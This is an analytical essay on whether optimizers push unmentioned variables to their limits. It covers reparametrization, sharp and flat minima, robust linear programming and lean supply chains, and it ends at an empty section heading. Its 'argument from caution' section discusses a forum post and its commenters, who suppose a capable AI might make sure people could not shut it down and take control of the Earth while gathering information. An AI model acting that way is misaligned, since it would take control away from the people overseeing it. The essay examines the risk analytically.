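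People who discuss the claim usually mean something else by "extreme". Neth means that a variable is at its lower bound. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* refers to unusual values that people wouldn't encounter "naturally". Writers on AI risk often mean that the result would be terrible. A value can therefore be extreme because it is at the limit of what is feasible, because it is rare, or because it is very good or bad for people.

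A value can be at the limit of its range, rare, or harmful without being all three. Stigler's cheapest diet leaves 72 of 77 foods at their lower limit of zero, but many households buy no cabbage and come to no harm. An office temperature of 50 degrees Celsius is rare and harmful, but it is below the upper limit if the heating can reach 60.

*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that misbehaviour in extreme cases matters because the best solution to a problem "tends to occur at the extremes", and cites Russell's sentence and the vertex theorem. But the meaning of "extreme" changes within the argument, since an extreme case for an AI is presumably an unusual situation, while the theorem is about limits set by constraints. The argument also works only if the corner is unusual. The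 corners in WingBench were far from any typical wing, but a diet without cabbage is not unusual.

### At the limit of what is feasible

Changing dollars to cents, or Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplies a variable by a constant and may add another constant. The midpoint of two feasible points is still their midpoint after the change. A vertex is a feasible point that isn't the midpoint of any two others, so it stays a vertex.

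Other relabellings are nonlinear. Suppose the school divides its 100 hours between maths and reading only, and records the square roots of the hours, *u* = √*a* for maths and *v* = √*b* for reading. The constraint *a* + *b* ≤ 100 becomes *u*² + *v*² ≤ 100, so the sloping edge of the feasible set becomes a quarter circle. Fifty hours of each subject was the midpoint of two other feasible plans on the original scale, but it is not the midpoint of any two on the new scale, so it is now an extreme point, as 100 hours of maths is.

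The score 2*a* + *b* becomes 2*u*² + *v*², and the best plan is still 100 hours of maths. But knowing that some best plan is an extreme point no longer rules out any way of dividing the 100 hours. The school also can't judge the objective's shape separately from the edge's. The score √*a* + √*b* has diminishing returns in hours but becomes the linear objective *u* + *v*, and the best plan is still 50 hours of each subject because the edge is now curved.

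A theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1912 implies that a continuous, reversible relabelling keeps boundary points on the boundary and interior points in the interior. This requires the feasible set to have as many dimensions as there are variables. If an equation ties the variables together, as when three shares of time add up to 1, the theorem applies only after one variable is eliminated.

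The relabelling must also cover the limits. The statistics program Stan converts probabilities between 0 and 1 to a scale that covers the whole number line, as Stan's *Posteriors with unbounded densities* explains. A probability of 0.95 becomes about 2.9 and 0.999 becomes about 6.9, but 0 and 1 have no values on the new scale. If an optimizer keeps pushing a probability towards 1, the converted value therefore grows forever without reaching a limit.

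### Which variables to list

Brouwer's theorem is about the solution as a whole, while Russell's claim is about single variables. A variable at its limit stays there if someone relabels each variable separately, but it may not if the relabelling mixes variables.

In the diamond-shaped park, the walker who went as far east as possible was halfway between the northern and southern limits. If we turn the map so that its axes run north-east and south-east, the park becomes a square, and the walker is at the upper limit of both coordinates without having moved.

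Neth compares the difficulty of choosing a utility function to a problem in philosophy. In 1946 Nelson Goodman objected that formal theories of inductive reasoning give sensible results only if someone first chooses sensible basic terms. His best-known example of a bad term is "grue", which roughly means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Rudolf Carnap, who had developed one of these theories, agreed that choosing the terms required a further theory. The same difficulty affects the choice of which variables to list.

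The remedy is to name the variable before looking at the solution. Safety spending is a reasonable choice because people care about it. Someone who searches afterwards can always find an extreme when a constraint binds, because the combination of variables in that constraint, such as total spending, is at its limit. The limit should also be real, unlike the GAMS modeller's artificial cap of ten billion.

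### Rare compared with what?

How rare a value is depends on its rank. For a low level of safety spending, for example, rank can be measured as the share of past years in which spending was that low or lower. Changing the units or scale can't change that share if the values stay in the same order.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) applies the same idea to whole outcomes. It counts the possible outcomes that the optimizer ranks at least as high as the actual one, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an optimizer achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. The share is a quarter, or two bits of optimization, one for each halving. This measures how rare the optimizer's success is, but doesn't show that any omitted variable has a rare value. A restaurant could serve a record number of meals with the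 music at its usual volume.

Whether a value counts as extreme depends on what it is compared with. A commenter on *AGI is likely to be cautious* said that an unbreakable hold on Earth is "not extreme by cosmic standards", though nothing in human history would match it. Another commenter, on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Any measure of rarity needs a default distribution to reflect this difference, and the commenter thought that finding the right one "is the entire problem, basically".

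Treating every value as equally likely still requires choosing a scale. Suppose a ship can cover 500 nautical miles at any speed from 5 to 25 knots, so the trip takes between 20 and 100 hours. The share of trips made at 6 knots or slower is 5% if all speeds are equally likely, but 21% if all durations are. The earlier calculation, in which a randomly set variable had a 2% chance of being extreme, also depended on a choice of scale.

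The size of a number is even less reliable. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem* argues that arithmetic on test scores reveals nothing real unless the scores have natural units. Grams have a natural zero, so ten grams of salt is ten times as much as one gram, and the ratio is the same in ounces. But 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, as converting both to Fahrenheit shows.

In the table below, a bent scale relabels each variable separately and keeps its values in order.

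| Meaning of "extreme" | New units | Bent scale | Mixed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is on the boundary | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| The solution is a vertex | Survives | Can fail | Survives if the mixing is linear |
| One variable is at its limit | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| Rare among recorded cases | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| Rare if all values are equally likely | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
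| A large number | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Bad according to true utility | Survives | Survives | Survives |

### When units change the solution itself

So far, relabelling has only changed the description of a solution. With some algorithms, it also changes which solution comes out.

Suppose *x* and *y* are lengths in centimetres that must add up to 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 1), and gradient descent finds it when it starts from zero. If *y* is recorded in millimetres instead, the constraint becomes *x* + *y*/10 = 2, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is *x* = 1.98 and *y* = 0.198 millimetres, or about (1.98, 0.02) in centimetres. If neither length can be negative, *y* is now almost at its lower limit.

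Gradient descent goes to the same place. The loss changes a tenth as much per millimetre as per centimetre, so the number for *y*, in millimetres, changes by a tenth as much as the number for *x*, in centimetres. A millimetre is also a tenth as long as a centimetre, so *y* moves a hundredth as far as *x* in real distance.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) attributes the problem to leaving out the *metric*, the rule for measuring distance between nearby points. People usually assume, without stating it, that one unit of any variable counts as much as one unit of any other. If they state the rule and convert it along with the variables, ten millimetres count as one centimetre and the smallest solution is (1, 1) again. Gradient descent with very small steps then follows the same path in any coordinates.

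This keeps a choice of scale consistent but doesn't determine which scale to choose. Counting a centimetre of *x* the same as a centimetre of *y* seems natural, but there is no similarly natural way to equate hours of rest with dollars of safety spending.

If the problem has a single best point, an exact optimizer finds it in any units. The exception is an objective that depends on the scale, such as a *probability density*, which is probability per unit of the scale. In an example from Stan's guide, an event has happened in nine trials out of nine. With the guide's starting assumptions, the density for the event's true probability rises without limit as that probability approaches 1. On Stan's stretched scale, the same beliefs have their highest density at a probability of 0.95. Maximizing the density therefore gives a corner solution on the original scale and an interior solution on the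 stretched one. In a related case, the robots used their motors' limits more or less often depending on where programmers measured entropy.

### The dispute over flat minima

Neural network researchers have had a similar argument about *flat minima*. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which the loss is lower than at any nearby setting. It is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. According to a long-standing hypothesis, networks at flat minima *generalize* better, meaning they do better on new data.

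Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the usual measures of flatness depend on how the network represents a function. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, apply a ReLU and multiply the result by a second weight. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then give the same output for every input. If the correct output for an input of 1 is 1 and the loss is the squared error, adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the loss from 0 to 0.01 for (1, 1) and from 0 to 1 for (10, 0.1).

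Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any minimum of a ReLU network has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp, if sharpness means the greatest curvature of the loss. If flatness instead means the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, all these minima are infinitely flat. They concluded that flatness "can not be divorced from the particular parametrization" of the model or its inputs.

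Kristiadi and colleagues showed that measuring curvature relative to the metric removes the dependence on coordinates. This doesn't resolve the example, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinates. The researchers left such symmetries for future work. *Adaptive sharpness*, an earlier proposal, resolves the example by making each change proportional to the size of the weight. Adding 10% to the second weight raises the loss to 0.01 at both points.

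A definition that is unaffected by relabelling may still not predict anything useful. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in 56 image classifiers trained from scratch. Its correlation with errors on new images was close to zero or negative. In several of their experiments, sharper minima did better on data unlike the training data.

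*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used two other measures designed not to change under such rescaling. It found that standard training aids, including one intended to find flat minima, often led to sharper minima and better performance on new data. But among networks trained without these aids, flatter minima went with a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data. Theoretical work continues, as in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026).

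Russell's claim is in a similar position. "Safety spending is at its lower limit" has a definite meaning once someone has named the variable and the constraints, so the claim isn't empty. But it doesn't follow that anyone is worse off.

### Judging the harm

True utility depends on the outcome, not on the numbers used to describe it. An accident caused by a lack of safety spending is equally bad whether the accounts are in dollars or cents.

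Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to measure side effects without reference to human values. An *impact measure* scores how much a system changes the world, so that designers can penalize large changes. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that such a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where judging what happens to the water requires knowing something about people's preferences. Similarly, most of the variables that describe a room are the positions of air molecules, and people don't care if one molecule is against the wall, at the extreme of its range.

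Utility also has a scale problem, because adding a constant to every score changes percentage losses without changing any choices. With a true utility of *m* + 12*s*, the restaurant lost 20 points out of 170, or about 12 percent. If every score were 1,000 points higher, the same loss would be 1.7 percent. Measuring from the worst possible outcome would fix the zero, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that when a measure of optimization does this, adding one terrible outcome that never happens can make the result arbitrarily small. Comparing the corner with today avoids the problem, since it only requires knowing which is better.

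*AGI is likely to be cautious* suggests asking whether a change is reversible instead of whether a value is extreme. Relabelling doesn't affect whether anyone can restore an earlier state. But the post concedes that the universe can never return exactly to an earlier state, so someone still has to choose which details count. Reversibility also differs from being at a limit. A factory that cuts its safety budget to zero can restore it next year, but it can't undo an accident that happened in the meantime.

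## Testing whether a corner solution survives errors in the data

A vertex in *n* variables meets *n* limits exactly, which leaves no room for error in those limits. Some are exact by nature, such as the rule that safety spending can't be negative, but others contain numbers that somebody measured or guessed. The factory's best plan, 50 widgets at a cost of 2 each, spends the whole budget of 100. If widgets really cost 2.02, the plan costs 101 and is *infeasible*, meaning that it breaks a constraint. A plan for 45 widgets would stay within the budget at any cost up to 2.22 each.

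Diets have the same weakness. Dantzig's vinegar was an obvious data error, but a menu still looks normal when the data are off by 1 percent. Stigler's cheapest diet provides exactly the required amount of five nutrients, so beans with slightly less calcium than the tables list could leave the eater short of calcium. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) works through a diet in which the vitamin C content of apples varies. The standard linear program assumes average apples, and its diet falls outside the permitted range of vitamin C in seven scenarios. A diet that allows for the variation does better but costs somewhat more.

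### A shortage and a price rise

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, describe a company that makes two drugs from the same active agent, which it can extract from either of two raw materials. Under the most profitable plan, the company spends its entire $100,000 budget, buys 439 kilograms of the second material and none of the first, makes 17,552 packs of one drug and none of the other, and earns a profit of $8,820.

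This plan uses every gram of the agent. If the material contains 2 percent less agent than expected, the company can make only 17,201 packs. It has already paid for the material, and its planned profit was only 8.8 percent of its spending, so the shortfall cuts the profit by more than a fifth.

A tiny change in prices can also make the best plan switch to another vertex. A gram of the agent costs $9,995 from the second material and $10,000 from the first. If the second material's price rose by 0.1 percent, from $199.90 to $200.10 a kilogram, a gram from it would cost $10,005. The best plan would then be to buy 877 kilograms of the first material and none of the second.

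A company that kept buying the second material would earn only about $48 less than one that switched. The two vertices are almost tied, which is why the plan jumps and why picking the wrong one hardly affects the profit. The choice may have more effect on something the objective omits, such as waste. Nearly all of either material is waste, so switching doubles the waste and raises profit by about half a percent.

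In the factory, by contrast, the best safety spending is zero for any widget cost from 1.9 to 2.1, even though the best number of widgets falls from 52.6 to 47.6 over that range. Safety spending stays at zero because it adds nothing to the widget count, whatever a widget costs. The two raw materials can change places because both contribute to profit, and a small error can alter which contributes more.

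To test a real model, someone can change the uncertain numbers within their plausible errors, check whether the old plan still satisfies the constraints, then solve the model again and record the omitted variable's value. If the variable is at the same limit in every run, like safety spending, errors of that size don't explain the corner. If it jumps from run to run, like the waste, a single solution is poor evidence of where the variable will end up.

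### Ninety standard problems

*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) checked how often small errors make a best plan infeasible. It used 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard collection for testing solvers that includes some real applications. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which numbers were uncertain. They treated simple fractions and everything in the equality constraints as exact, and the remaining "ugly" numbers, such as −8.598819, as measurements, as they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002).

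They then changed the uncertain numbers at random by up to 0.01 percent and checked whether the original solutions still met the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of the required amount. In six of those 13, the violation exceeded 100 percent, and in one of them, PILOT4, it reached as much as 210,000 percent.

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a sum to be at least 23.4, and the solution meets this exactly. If the uncertain numbers can be wrong by 0.1 percent, the sum can fall short by about 105, or 450 percent of the requirement. Ben-Tal and colleagues tried 1,000 sets of random errors of this size. The solution broke the constraint in half of them and fell short by more than 150 percent of the requirement in 18 percent of them.

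This is because the constraint, at the solution, subtracts about 104,935 from about 104,958, which leaves 23.4. The larger number is exact, but an error of 0.1 percent in the smaller one is 105. The figure of 450 percent sounds alarming partly because it compares that shortfall with 23.4, when it is only 0.1 percent of 104,935. How much the shortfall matters depends on what the 23.4 represents. If it is the output left over for customers, the shortfall leaves them with nothing.

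For every NETLIB problem, a plan that could withstand errors of 0.1 percent, ten times the size of those in the first test, had an objective value less than 1 percent worse than the best plan's. So even in the 13 problems whose best plans were sensitive to errors, other plans were almost as good and much less sensitive.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's study is strong evidence that a solver can report an optimal plan that would fail in practice, with no sign of the problem in its output. But NETLIB isn't a random sample of real decisions, and 77 of the 90 solutions passed the 50 percent test. The study also tested only the solution that one solver returned for each problem. Where several plans tied for best, another might have held up better.

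### Robust optimization

*Robust optimization* considers only plans that satisfy the constraints for every combination of data in a chosen *uncertainty set*, and picks the one with the best guaranteed score.

Suppose the factory makes two products, in amounts *x* and *y*, and the objective is *x* + *y*. Each unit should cost 1, but either product's cost could turn out up to 10 percent higher. Safety spending, *s*, is again missing from the objective. Without any allowance for error, the constraint is

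*x* + *y* + *s* ≤ 100.

In 1973 A. L. Soyster proposed planning for the worst value of every uncertain number at once:

1.1*x* + 1.1*y* + *s* ≤ 100.

The factory can then make only 90.9 units. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call this approach "extremely conservative", because separate numbers generally can't all be at their worst together. They recommend an uncertainty set in the shape of an *ellipsoid*, or stretched ball. It can include cases where one number is very bad or several are moderately bad, while leaving out the cases where all of them are very bad. For the factory, the constraint becomes

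*x* + *y* + *s* + 0.1Ω√(*x*² + *y*²) ≤ 100,

where Ω sets the level of caution. When Ω is 1, the best plan is 46.7 units of each product. Making only one product would again limit output to 90.9, so splitting production reduces the reserve the factory needs. If the errors follow a bell curve, setting Ω to 5.24 keeps the chance of breaking a constraint to about one in a million.

The square root makes this constraint curved, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, kept it linear with a *budget of uncertainty*, written Γ, which is the number of coefficients in a constraint that can reach their worst values together. If the expected coefficient of *x*ⱼ is *a*ⱼ, and it could be higher by *d*ⱼ, the constraint is

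Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of *d*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ|) ≤ *b*.

Setting Γ to zero ignores the errors, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's version. With Γ = 1, the factory has to be able to pay if either product costs 10 percent more, but not both:

1.1*x* + *y* + *s* ≤ 100 and *x* + 1.1*y* + *s* ≤ 100.

| Allowance for error | Best plan for the two products | Total units | Safety spending |
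|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any split | 100 | 0 |
| Soyster's worst case | Any split | 90.9 | 0 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | 46.7 of each | 93.4 | 0 |
| Budget of uncertainty, Γ = 1 | 47.6 of each | 95.2 | 0 |

Soyster's version and the budget version are linear programs, so each still has a best point at a vertex. The plan with 47.6 of each product is the vertex where the two budget constraints meet. Robustness moves the corner inward. Here both products end up with moderate values, but safety spending stays at zero in every row.

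The drug company's robust plan is also a corner solution. The agent content of the first raw material varies by only 0.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the second, so the company buys only the first. It still spends the whole budget and makes only one drug.

### What the margin costs

*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines the *price of robustness* as how much worse a robust plan performs if the data turn out as expected. For the drug company, the robust plan guarantees $8,295, about 6 percent less than the original plan was projected to earn. But if the second material's content is equally likely to be 2 percent below or 2 percent above its expected value, the original plan earns an average of about 11 percent less than projected.

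Bertsimas and Sim measured how much value a solution loses when it is protected against errors in the data. Their problem was to choose which of 200 items to load when the total weight can't exceed 4,000 and each weight could be wrong by 10 percent. Full protection, as in Soyster's method, reduced the value of the load by 5.5 percent. When they allowed up to a 0.57 percent chance of overloading, the reduction was only 1.54 percent.

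Partial protection is effective because independent errors tend to cancel out. If *n* uncertain coefficients have independent, symmetric errors, and the solution is protected against Γ of them being at their worst, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−Γ²/(2*n*)). With 100 coefficients, protecting against 30 limits this chance to about 1.1 percent. A factory making equal amounts of 100 products would then need a reserve of 3 percent of its expected costs instead of 10 percent. Errors with a common cause, such as a rise in energy prices that affects every product, don't cancel out, so the guarantee no longer applies.

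The loss isn't always this small. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna with 40 rings, weighting each ring's signal to minimize the strongest response from unwanted directions while keeping the response from the wanted directions between 0.9 and 1. They then simulated manufacturing errors of up to 0.1 percent in each weight.

| Design | Unwanted response, no errors | Unwanted response, errors up to 0.1% |
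|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 |
| Robust, worst case for every weight | 0.110 | about 0.11 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | about 0.065 |

The better of the two robust designs would score more than three times worse than the ordinary optimum if both were built exactly as specified. But nobody could build the ordinary optimum accurately enough to benefit from its better score, so an engineer would give up little by choosing a robust design.

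### Choosing the uncertainty set

Robust linear programming is now a standard tool. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski work through the drug company's problem and its robust version in *Robust linear Optimization*, a section of the manual for the commercial solver MOSEK. *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens* (2025) describes an attempt to teach ChatGPT to derive robust versions of linear problems and write the code to solve them.

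The harder part is deciding which errors to guard against. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have studied budgets of uncertainty for well over 20 years but still largely don't know how to build them from data in a principled way, and it proposes a method. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) points out that an uncertainty set that is too large can be useless. If the drug company's set included the possibility that neither raw material contained any agent, its only robust plan would be to make nothing.

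Much recent work uses *conformal prediction*, which sets the size of the uncertainty set from past forecasting errors. Suppose a company has 99 past forecasts that it didn't use to build its forecasting model. If it takes the 95th smallest error as its margin, the next error will fall within that margin at least 95 percent of the time, provided the future resembles the past. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) also adapts the shape of a flat-sided set to the decision, so that the plan allows for the errors that would affect it most. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) analyses how the quality of the forecasts and the shape of the set determine how much performance a plan gives up to be robust.

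A planner can also give up less for robustness by postponing some decisions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* distinguishes decisions that a planner must make now from those that can wait for better data. A company that orders stock every month can base each order on the demand so far, so its first order doesn't have to cover every possible year. The paper reports that even simple rules for adjusting later decisions to the data can make robust plans much less conservative.

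None of these methods makes a plan robust in general. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example of a plan designed for one uncertainty set that is less robust than the ordinary plan when judged by another set. For the same reason, robust optimization doesn't automatically protect omitted variables.

In an example from their survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski searched for the stiffest bridge-like arrangement of bars of a given total weight under one particular load. The best design bent 17 times as much under a badly placed load only a hundredth as large, because the objective didn't include stiffness under any other load. When they added small stray loads to the uncertainty set, the new design could withstand them and bent only 0.2 percent more under the main load. But, as with the salt in Dantzig's diet, someone had to know that stray loads mattered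 before adding them.

### The argument from caution

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a 2023 forum post, applies similar reasoning to a very capable AI. According to the post, optimizers are likely to push unmentioned variables to extremes only if they know their environment perfectly, and no real system does. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible might have to allow for unknown physics, or for rivals that would notice its power use and destroy it. It would therefore learn more before doing anything irreversible, and use only the resources it was sure it could spare.

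The argument is right that uncertainty can make an optimizer hold back. In the factory example, the robust plans keep money in reserve in case products cost more than expected, but they spend none of it on safety because safety can't affect the number of products.

An optimizer that maximizes average output will spend on safety only if safety might affect output. Suppose an accident might destroy the original factory's whole output of 50 widgets unless the factory spends 10 on safety, which lowers output to 45. The optimizer will spend the 10 only if the chance of losing everything is above 10 percent. If accidents injure workers without stopping production, it will spend nothing on safety, however uncertain it is about everything else.

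Even when caution preserves something, it may preserve less than people want. The post suggests that an AI could hedge by storing everyone's DNA, in which case killing people wouldn't necessarily count as irreversible. The author therefore doubts that the argument makes human survival any more likely.

A worst-case optimizer would be more protective. If its uncertainty set included the accident, it would spend the 10 on safety however unlikely the accident was, because its worst outcome would then be 45 widgets instead of zero. But its choice would depend on which possibilities the set included. As a commenter on the post observed, an AI could justify any action by imagining a powerful observer who would punish it for doing anything else.

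Learning more can also require extreme actions. The same commenter suggested that an AI could want a telescope that takes "a decent chunk of Earth's resources" to find out what might be in distant parts of the universe, and would want to make sure people couldn't shut it down in the meantime. It might take control of the Earth without killing anyone, which would leave it time to decide whether killing people would be a mistake. Another commenter objected that the post never considers whether seeking information would itself lead to extremes.

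The author replied that textbook optimization lets an algorithm try any values in any order, whereas some real states, such as the Earth being inside a black hole, can never be undone. This is a good reason not to experiment recklessly, but an AI can also try extreme plans in a model of the world, as a solver does, without doing anything irreversible. Once the AI trusts the model, this caution no longer keeps its final plan away from a corner. The post itself expects the paperclip spree to "come eventually", so caution would mostly delay it. Even that delay might not last if, as another commenter feared, a more reckless AI overtook the cautious ones.

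Neither the post nor the replies report any measurements of how cautious a real system would be. The author expects more caution from systems trained to give more weight to the distant future, and less from AIs that are only slightly more capable than people. An experiment would have to distinguish caution about the system's own goal from concern for what the goal omits. One way would be to compare how the system treats an omitted variable that might affect its score later with how it treats one that it knows never will.

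## A case from business: supply chains with no spare stock

Spare stock protects a factory in the same way that a margin protects a robust plan, by letting production continue when a delivery is late or demand exceeds the forecast. But stock ties up money and fills warehouses, and over the past few decades many companies have tried to hold as little as possible. Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, cites surveys in which about 70 percent of manufacturers used lean methods, and reports that US companies' inventories have fallen by about 20 percent relative to sales since 1970.

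People rather than a solver made these decisions, but they were trying to improve a score with limited money, so the same checks apply. The omitted variable is *resilience*, the ability to keep producing or recover quickly when supplies fail.

### What Toyota was aiming at

Lean production began at the Japanese carmaker Toyota. One of its two pillars is *just-in-time* delivery, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. Toyota traces the idea to a remark by its founder, Kiichiro Toyoda, and says its staff laid the foundations by trial and error in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The other pillar is *jidoka*, which means stopping work as soon as something goes wrong so that defects don't spread. The stated aims are to eliminate waste and deliver cars quickly, at low cost and with high quality.

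Low stock helps quality because it exposes mistakes sooner. Suppose a machine makes 100 brackets a day, and the next workstation takes its brackets from a queue of 1,000. If the machine starts drilling holes in the wrong place, the next workstation won't receive a bad bracket for ten days, and by then there will be 1,000 of them. With a queue of 50, workers there would find the fault in half a day.

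An account that includes only storage costs leaves out both this benefit and the loss of resilience. Leaving things out of the objective can therefore lead a company to hold too much stock or too little.

### How much stock to hold

The standard formula comes from the *newsvendor model*, named after a newspaper seller who has to decide each morning how many copies to buy. Unsold copies are worthless by the evening, and running out means losing sales. The best stock is the amount that will cover demand with a probability of

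shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost),

where the shortage cost is the loss from each missing unit and the surplus cost is the loss from each unsold one.

Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs the seller 9 and each unsold unit costs 1. An extra unit is then worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is above 10 percent, so the seller should stock enough to cover demand 90 percent of the time. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the seller needs 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 units, including 26 units of spare stock above average demand.

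| Stock | Average left over | Average shortage | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 80 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 196.7 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 79.8 |
| 126 | 26.9 | 0.9 | 35.1 |
| 160 | 60.0 | less than 0.1 | 60.1 |

If the seller leaves out the shortage cost, the formula gives 0/(0 + 1) = 0, so the best choice is to stock nothing. The only cost still counted is that of leftovers, which is lowest when there is nothing to sell. Spare stock disappears for the same reason that safety spending did in the factory, because it uses money that could go elsewhere and the calculation gives its benefit no monetary value.

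A real company would notice empty shelves, so it would never leave out the shortage cost entirely. It is more likely to count lost sales on ordinary days but ignore rare disasters or the customers who never come back. If it puts the shortage cost at 3 instead of 9, the formula gives about 113 units, and if it uses 1, the formula gives 100. Underestimating the shortage cost lowers the calculated stock gradually, and the stock falls to zero only if the company omits that cost completely.

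Retailers provide some evidence that the best stock level is usually between the extremes. Mays Business School's *Empty shelves vs. excess product* (2018) describes research in which some firms had cut stock too far and were "having to back down". Small retailers reached that point sooner than large ones, which have more resources to keep up with demand.

When disruptions are rare, however, a company that counts every cost can still be right to hold no spare stock. Suppose a supplier may shut down for 20 days, and each day without parts costs the factory 50. Keeping one more day's worth of parts costs 1 a year. If the chance of a shutdown is 5 percent a year, each day's stock saves an average of 2.5 a year, so the factory should hold all 20 days' worth. If the chance is 1 percent, each day's stock saves only 0.5, so the factory should hold none. The benefit and the cost are both linear up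 to 20 days, so the best plan is to hold either 20 days' worth or nothing. A company with no spare stock may therefore have ignored the risk, or it may have judged the risk correctly and decided that the stock wasn't worth the money.

### Lean firms in good years and bad ones

Ortiz, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, searched news reports and company filings to find when about 185 publicly traded manufacturers adopted just-in-time production. He compared them with other manufacturers in a sample of about 2,500 firms covering 1971 to 2019. After adoption, a firm's inventory fell by about 13 percent relative to sales, its sales rose by 9 percent, and its sales per worker rose by 7.5 percent. Adopters' sales growth was about 17 percent less volatile than that of other firms in the same sector.

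Successful firms may be more likely to adopt the method, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement it caused. They do suggest that lean firms aren't more fragile in every way, since ordinary fluctuations in business affected them less.

Supply problems affected adopters more. When severe weather hit the area around a supplier's headquarters, adopters' sales fell by 8.6 percent more than those of the supplier's other customers, and their employment by 6.6 percent more. This comparison covers only 172 firms. A looser comparison with 349 firms found an extra fall in sales of 2.5 percent, which could be due to chance. The supplier's factories may be far from its headquarters, which probably makes the measured effect smaller than the real one.

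To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Ortiz built a model in which firms decide whether to adopt just-in-time production, and fitted it separately to the years before and after 1990. In normal times, the leaner post-1990 economy has 8.8 percent higher profits and 7.75 percent higher output than the pre-1990 economy. Ortiz then simulated a sudden rise in the cost of ordering materials, large enough to reduce the post-1990 economy's output by 2.2 percent, which matches the fall in US output in 2020. The pre-1990 economy's output initially fell by about 1.7 percentage points less.

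The leaner economy still produces more during the crisis. If normal output is 107.75 in the leaner economy and 100 in the other, the crisis lowers it to about 105.4 and 99.5. Someone who cared only about total output would prefer the leaner economy, although a worker who lost a job in its deeper slump might not. Part of the leaner economy's advantage comes from cheaper ordering, which also reduces the need for stock.

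The size of the extra slump depends heavily on how the model is built. In *Spread Too Thin*, an earlier version of the paper, Ortiz (2022) found that the contraction was only about 15 percent deeper in an economy that used just-in-time production than in one that didn't. In the later version, the leaner economy loses more than twice as much output over the whole recovery.

French data provide a more direct test of the value of stock. In *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms*, Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2024) studied companies that bought parts or materials from China when it locked down in early 2020. Their sales fell an average of 5 percent relative to other firms. Those with plenty of stock before the crisis avoided a drop in exports. Buying from several countries helped only if the Chinese inputs were standardized and substitutes were available.

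### The 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 struck a part of Japan that produced less than 5 percent of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used records covering about half of all Japanese firms to trace how the damage spread. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms whose suppliers were in the disaster area, and 2.8 points lower at the customers of those firms.

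Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. In their model, the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. The study shows how far a disruption can spread, but it doesn't compare firms that had different amounts of stock.

Toyota changed its own policy after the earthquake. *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Shirouzu, Reuters, March 2021) reports that the company realized computer chips took too long to replace and required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth, depending on how long an order took to arrive. Toyota also built a database of its suppliers and their suppliers. Fortune (2021) reports that the database cut the time Toyota needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

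Toyota and its affiliates kept very little stock of other parts. After another earthquake in 2016, one affiliate, Aisin, planned to move production to a different plant. It told reporters that it didn't hold enough stock to last a week or a month (Fortune, 2016). Earlier that year, a fire at an affiliate's steel plant had halted Toyota's production for a week.

This mixture makes sense in the newsvendor model because running out of chips for months costs far more than losing a few days' production of a part that another plant can make. Toyota seems to have kept just-in-time production but raised its estimate of the shortage cost for particular parts.

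### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

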